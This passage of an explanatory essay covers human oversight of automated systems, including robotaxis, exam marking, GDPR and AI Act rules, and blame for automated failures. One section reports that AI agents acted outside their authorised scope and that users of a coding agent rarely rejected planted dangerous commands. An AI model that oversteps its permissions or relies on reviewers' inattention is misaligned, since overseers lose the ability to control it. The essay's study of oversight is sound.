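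The argument relies on a long chain of events, which people could break. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Institutions can evidently take decisions back, as England did when it abandoned its calculated grades within four days of releasing them, and as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways less than a week after its cars drove into a closed road. But both reversals followed a sudden and visible failure, and Kulveit and colleagues think such a failure might never come.

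What an institution delegates also matters. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go. New York lets an algorithm assign school places, but people set the priorities and can change them. A system that learns what makes a good applicant takes over a more important part of the decision, because it partly sets the goal. The argument therefore gives more reason for caution about automating student selection than about automating driving.

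Requiring a person to approve each decision wouldn't ensure that people stay in control. A country could have an official sign every grade and admission decision while software settled nearly all of them, and its statistics would still count them as human decisions. A better test would be whether anyone could still change the rules, and whether enough people understood the work to know when the rules should change.

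### From driverless taxis to general-purpose agents

Waymo's safety record is weak evidence that AI is ready to make other decisions. Waymo's software does one task, on roads that the company has mapped, and anyone can count the crashes. A general-purpose model working as an agent may write software and handle someone's email, and it can run commands that nobody listed in advance. Its work has no obvious unit comparable to a mile, so its error rate is hard to define. The method used for driverless cars, stating limits and testing each version within them, still applies to these agents.

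Limits on what AI agents may do need testing. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all reported that agents had acted outside their authorised scope. Some of these agents reached real organisations' systems, while the institute's tests took place in simulation. The reports show that telling an agent what it may do doesn't reliably confine it, but they don't show how often agents exceed their limits in ordinary use.

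Many people rely on the user to catch an AI's mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of its programming agent's requests to run a command. That rate isn't alarming by itself, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

In a more worrying experiment from the same article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and, once in each session, replaced a request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a much steeper decline than in Mackworth's clock test.

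The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also used the results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so independent researchers should repeat the experiment. Even so, the result fits the evidence on drivers and radar operators.

Users may pay more attention to bigger decisions. In Anthropic's figures, they rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some probably wanted a different design, so this doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often but also interrupted it more. They seem to be moving from checking every step to intervening when something looks wrong, which is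 closer to how a driver supervises a Level 2 car.

Poor supervision means that an institution can't make an untested agent acceptable by having someone approve its actions. It isn't a sufficient reason to remove the supervisor, though, since whatever replaces her might be worse. An exam board that wants to use a general-purpose model would do better to give the model a narrow job. The model could receive one answer and the mark scheme and return a mark, with no access to student records or the internet. The board could then test it much as it would test other marking software, and should have specialists try to break those restrictions before the first exam.

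## Who answers for an automated decision, and what does the law require?

In 2023, the person supervising the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors never charged Uber, although investigators also found serious faults in its software and safety management.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, even if she had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation.

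One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they shut off pumps that would have cooled it. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the reactor's water level, so they relied on the level in a different tank, which stayed full. Managers had also put up with faulty filters for weeks, yet the early headlines blamed human error.

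Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. Elish points out that under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, under those rules only the pilot can have failed. Ford used similar reasoning when it responded to the BlueCruise investigation by saying that nobody had found a defect.

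Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on its manufacturer. Elish thinks this was partly because the technicians had no way to see the fault, and partly because the story came out only after months of inquiries. Her cases are a handful of famous accidents, so they can't show how often operators take too much of the blame.

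In an experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020), people divided the blame for imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. They mostly blamed whichever one had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. Real juries may be harder on carmakers. In 2025, a Florida jury gave Tesla a third of the blame for a fatal crash in which the driver had been using the company's Autopilot and had reached for his phone. The jury gave the driver the rest.

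### When there is nobody to blame

The opposite worry is that removing the person leaves nobody answerable. The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) called this the "responsibility gap". When a machine learns, its maker can't fully predict what it will do and its user can't control it, so blaming either may seem unfair. Elish cites an older version of the problem from Helen Nissenbaum, who noted that so many people work on a computer system that each can plausibly blame someone else.

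In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because it had no driver. California had already passed a law to close this gap in its traffic code. Since July 2026, officers have been able to send a notice to the company instead.

A law can close most of the responsibility gap by naming a company in advance and making it answer for whatever the machine does, without anyone having to prove that an engineer foresaw the mistake. The rest is harder to close, because a company can't go to prison and a large one may treat fines as a running cost. Holding a supervisor responsible doesn't close it either if the supervisor could not have prevented the harm.

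### What people will accept from a machine

People's willingness to accept a machine's decision depends on what is being decided. Min Kyung Lee (2018) told participants about workplace decisions made by either a manager or an algorithm. Participants thought the two were about equally fair at scheduling work, but the algorithm was less fair at hiring and evaluating staff.

People also forgive machines less easily. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) had people bet on either their own predictions or a statistical model's, for example about how well business students would do. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it outperform a person. Together with Awad's result, this gives an institution a bad reason to keep a human reviewer, which is that the public may judge a machine's error less harshly if there is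 also a person to blame.

Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) asked people to rate the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. They rated the human judge as fairer overall, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision people could understand. An AI judge that did both could seem as fair as a human judge who did neither.

The timing of a hearing also affects how fair people think it is. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students had to meet a work target. Some could comment before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the process fairest, but those who commented afterwards still thought it fairer than those who couldn't comment did.

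That last finding means a student may feel better after an appeal that had no chance of succeeding, so her satisfaction doesn't show that the appeal corrects mistakes. An exam board has to measure separately whether it does.

### Britain makes a company answerable

Lawmakers have increasingly chosen to remove the human driver and make a company responsible. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* starts with a test of whether a car can drive itself "safely and legally" in a particular setting. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the safety principles behind the test must aim for cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than RAND's suggestion to allow cars that are a little safer than the average driver.

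Every authorised car must have a company responsible for how it drives, as SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains. If the car is designed to travel without anyone ready to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee it. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victim of a crash that a self-driving car causes, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

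The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses the term "user-in-charge" for a person who could take control of the car but isn't driving it. If a driver switches on an authorised motorway feature and the car then breaks the speed limit, she commits no offence, because a user-in-charge isn't answerable for the way the car drives. She could still commit an offence by being drunk or having no licence.

She loses her protection if the car signals her to take over and she lets the allotted time run out, or if she tampers with the car so that the feature works where it shouldn't. If she does take over, she isn't guilty of an offence that results from something the car did earlier, unless her own driving then falls below that of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". This directly addresses the moral crumple zone, because she can't be blamed for an emergency the car created just because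 she took over. Much will depend on how courts interpret "in the circumstances". Drivers in simulators have needed up to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, and a court would have to decide how much allowance to make for that.

She also has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time. Most of the evidence will be the car's own data, which the manufacturer may hold. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes access to that data as one of the main unsettled questions for insurers, though drivers have at least as much reason to worry about it. The government is still working out the detailed rules, and the industry expects wider use of approved cars from 2027.

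None of this protects the drivers in London's first robotaxi service, which Uber and the British company Wayve launched on 3 September 2026 with 15 cars. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that the companies licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit at the wheel and is legally responsible for the whole journey. A permit scheme for driverless services had been open since May, but no company had completed the scheme's first stage in London.

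On a test ride described in The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026), the driver kept his hands in his lap while the wheel turned by itself. Putting a trained driver in a new system is a sensible precaution, but the licence makes him answer for software he didn't write. His job is to monitor that software, which is the kind of work Bainbridge thought people do worst. Removing him will require a permit from a national agency and consent from Transport for London, according to Mondaq's *Autonomous Taxis Move One Step Closer In London*.

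### The UN and the United States

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a UN treaty from 1968, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since 2022, an amendment has allowed an automated system to satisfy that requirement if it meets technical standards and national law permits it. UN Regulation 157 sets such standards for Level 3 cars on motorways, at first up to 60 km/h and since 2023 up to 130 km/h. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before beginning an emergency stop.

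The United States has no national equivalent of Britain's Act. States decide who may operate a driverless car, and courts mostly settle who pays after a crash. Federal regulators set the rules for the vehicle itself, and in 2026 they began to remove requirements written for vehicles with a human driver.

In July, NHTSA allowed Amazon's Zoox to charge for rides in robotaxis with no steering wheel, provided state and local authorities also agree. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) also reports that NHTSA proposed in June to allow robotaxis without brake pedals. In October the agency proposed no longer requiring manual controls for turn signals, hazard lights and headlight beams in cars that only software can drive. That proposal, described in Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*, would also set a standard for optional cyan lamps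 showing that software is driving. One member of the public objected that people might cut in front of cars they know will yield.

Removing the steering wheel from a robotaxi needn't make it less safe, since passengers aren't supposed to drive. But it removes a fallback, so evidence about the software becomes more important. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, complained that Zoox had offered "no data behind the promises".

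The dispute over trucks is about the warning devices a driver must put out after stopping on a highway. The driver has ten minutes to place three of them, two about 100 feet from the truck, which a driverless truck can't do. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) reports that the federal truck-safety agency, FMCSA, has let Level 4 trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead, for five years from 7 October 2026.

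FMCSA had refused a similar request in 2024 because the request lacked "necessary monitoring controls". This time, truckers objected that a beacon might fail, or be hard to see if the truck is on its side. The agency replied that people also misplace triangles, and that it had no data showing that beacons fail more often. That is a weak argument for a safety exemption, since the agency also seems to have had little evidence that beacons are at least as reliable. A device 100 feet behind the truck gives a driver approaching at 65 mph about one extra second of warning, which could matter on a bend. A van driver who shares roads with driverless trucks has sued over the agency's earlier waivers, but in October a court refused to suspend them while it considers the case.

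These disputes are also about jobs. London has more than 120,000 taxi and private hire drivers. The Irish Times reports that New York's governor scaled back robotaxi plans after taxi drivers objected.

### Europe's right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) explains that in practice this right works as a general ban with three exceptions: a contract requires the decision, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it.

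Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. A law that authorises automation must include its own suitable safeguards. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data, so the GDPR can apply to exam marking.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an institution could add a person who approves everything. In December 2023, the same court partly closed it in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If SCHUFA had won, the woman would have had no remedy, because the lender couldn't explain the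 score and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores university applications. If admissions staff nearly always follow its scores, the scoring might count as the decision, even if a person signs the letter. A university that uses the score as one piece of evidence among several would be in a stronger legal position. The court didn't specify how often people must follow a score for the scoring to count as the decision, so the exact threshold is unknown.

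Dutch judges have also checked whether a process works as officially described. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes rulings from April 2023 in which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that several processes at the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola were automated decisions, including setting prices, scoring drivers for possible fraud and deactivating their accounts. Uber said that staff had reviewed the deactivations, but the court thought this review was little more than symbolic.

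### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. In education, these include AI used to decide on admissions, assess what students have learned, decide what level of education they receive or watch for cheating during tests. An automated essay marker is therefore high-risk. These duties mostly do not apply to self-driving cars, because the EU regulates them through its vehicle-safety rules.

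Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The institution that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them for uses such as these until 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

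For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. An exam board might be able to comply by having examiners inspect marks, monitor the software and stop it when something looks wrong. This could be better than having them approve every mark, but the board would still have to satisfy Article 22.

Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, criticised the policy papers that preceded the AI Act for ignoring decades of research on how badly people supervise machines. She thinks the demand for human control partly reflects a fear of losing it. A more serious reason, in her view, is that people connect the legitimacy of a legal decision with human agency. This may help explain why the law treats driving and education differently, since a university exercises authority over the applicants it rejects and a braking car exercises none.

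### Britain loosens the rule

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation may now make most significant decisions by machine alone if it tells people about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers add detail to the definition.

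Data-protection law is no longer much of an obstacle to a machine marking an ordinary essay alone in England, but Ofqual's rule on sole markers still is. It seems right that the stricter limit comes from the exam regulator, which can examine the evidence about marking, while a privacy law has to cover everything from loans to school places.

The EU may also relax its rule, though to a lesser extent. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The three exceptions and the right to challenge a decision would remain.

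### What makes a reviewer's involvement meaningful?

Under European regulators' guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider more than the machine's output. Levitina objects that the GDPR sets no standard for how well the reviewer must do the job. Adding a reviewer can also take a decision outside Article 22, and the institution may then conclude that it needn't tell anyone a machine was involved. A cursory review could therefore leave a person with fewer rights than no review. Levitina proposes that institutions disclose in every case how the person and the machine worked together, which would remove much of the incentive to add a token reviewer.

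The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has looked at why reviewers fail in practice. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which doesn't offer a legal interpretation, adopts four conditions for effective oversight:

- The reviewer has a working way to intervene.
- She has the information to judge the decision.
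- She is free to overrule it.
- She wants to protect the people it affects.

Between 2014 and 2019, software in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers could change a person's group, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare claimants, staff had targets for the number of debt notices they issued, and many sent them without a proper check.

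The fourth condition is the hardest to write into law. EDPS cites an experiment in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some got advice from a system designed to reduce bias and others from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the first system's advice than the second's, and they tended to put their company's interests first. A reviewer who works for the institution may share its reasons for wanting a particular answer.

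How often people agree with an automated system is a poor test of whether they are exercising their own judgment. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The police may have been deferring to the system, or its recommendations may usually have been right.

Airport security has a better test, in which software adds images of fictional weapons to the X-rays that screeners check, then tells them whether they noticed. An exam board could add 100 deliberately wrong marks to an examiner's queue. If she corrects 20, she catches about 20% of errors of that kind. The board could also include marks it knows to be right and measure how many she wrongly changes. An examiner who approves 400 marks an hour has nine seconds for each, and the board could use this test to find out quickly whether that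 is enough. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, though, or she may just learn to recognise which ones were planted.

### Can appeals and audits replace approval?

Article 22 already allows review after the decision in some cases, so the question is whether it protects people as well as approval beforehand. Suppose software gives 10,000 marks, of which 100 are too low and 100 too high. The table compares an examiner who must approve every mark beforehand with one who sees only appeals. The examiner who approves marks catches 20% of the errors but makes 0.5% of the correct marks wrong. Under the appeals system, half the students whose marks are too low appeal, along with 500 whose marks are right. Of the marks appealed, a careful re-marker corrects 90% of the errors but makes 2% of the correct marks wrong.

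| | Marks a person checks | Errors corrected | Correct marks spoiled | Wrong marks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every mark | 10,000 | 40 | 49 | 209 |
| Appeals only | 550 | 45 | 10 | 165 |

Appeals do better here with about a twentieth of the checks, which would leave the re-marker time to read each essay properly. The result would reverse if the examiner caught half the errors, so the board would have to measure these rates before choosing. Appeals also leave all 100 high marks in place, and they miss students who don't know they can appeal or can't afford to.

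Auditing a sample can find both kinds of error, but it corrects few marks directly. The EDPS objects that sampling looks at decisions only after they have taken effect and gives no protection to people outside the sample. The first objection is weaker for exams, because a board can check its sample before releasing results. To meet the second, the board would have to look for patterns in the errors and re-mark every essay they might affect.

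Appeals are less useful when the harm happens before the appeal is decided. A student who loses her university place in August may win her appeal in October and still have to wait a year, so a university would need to keep places open or decide urgent appeals within days. In a disciplinary case, a student should be able to respond before anyone decides, because her account may be the best evidence and a later appeal may not restore her reputation. An appeal can't undo a pedestrian's injuries, so driving regulators have to judge the system before it reaches the road.
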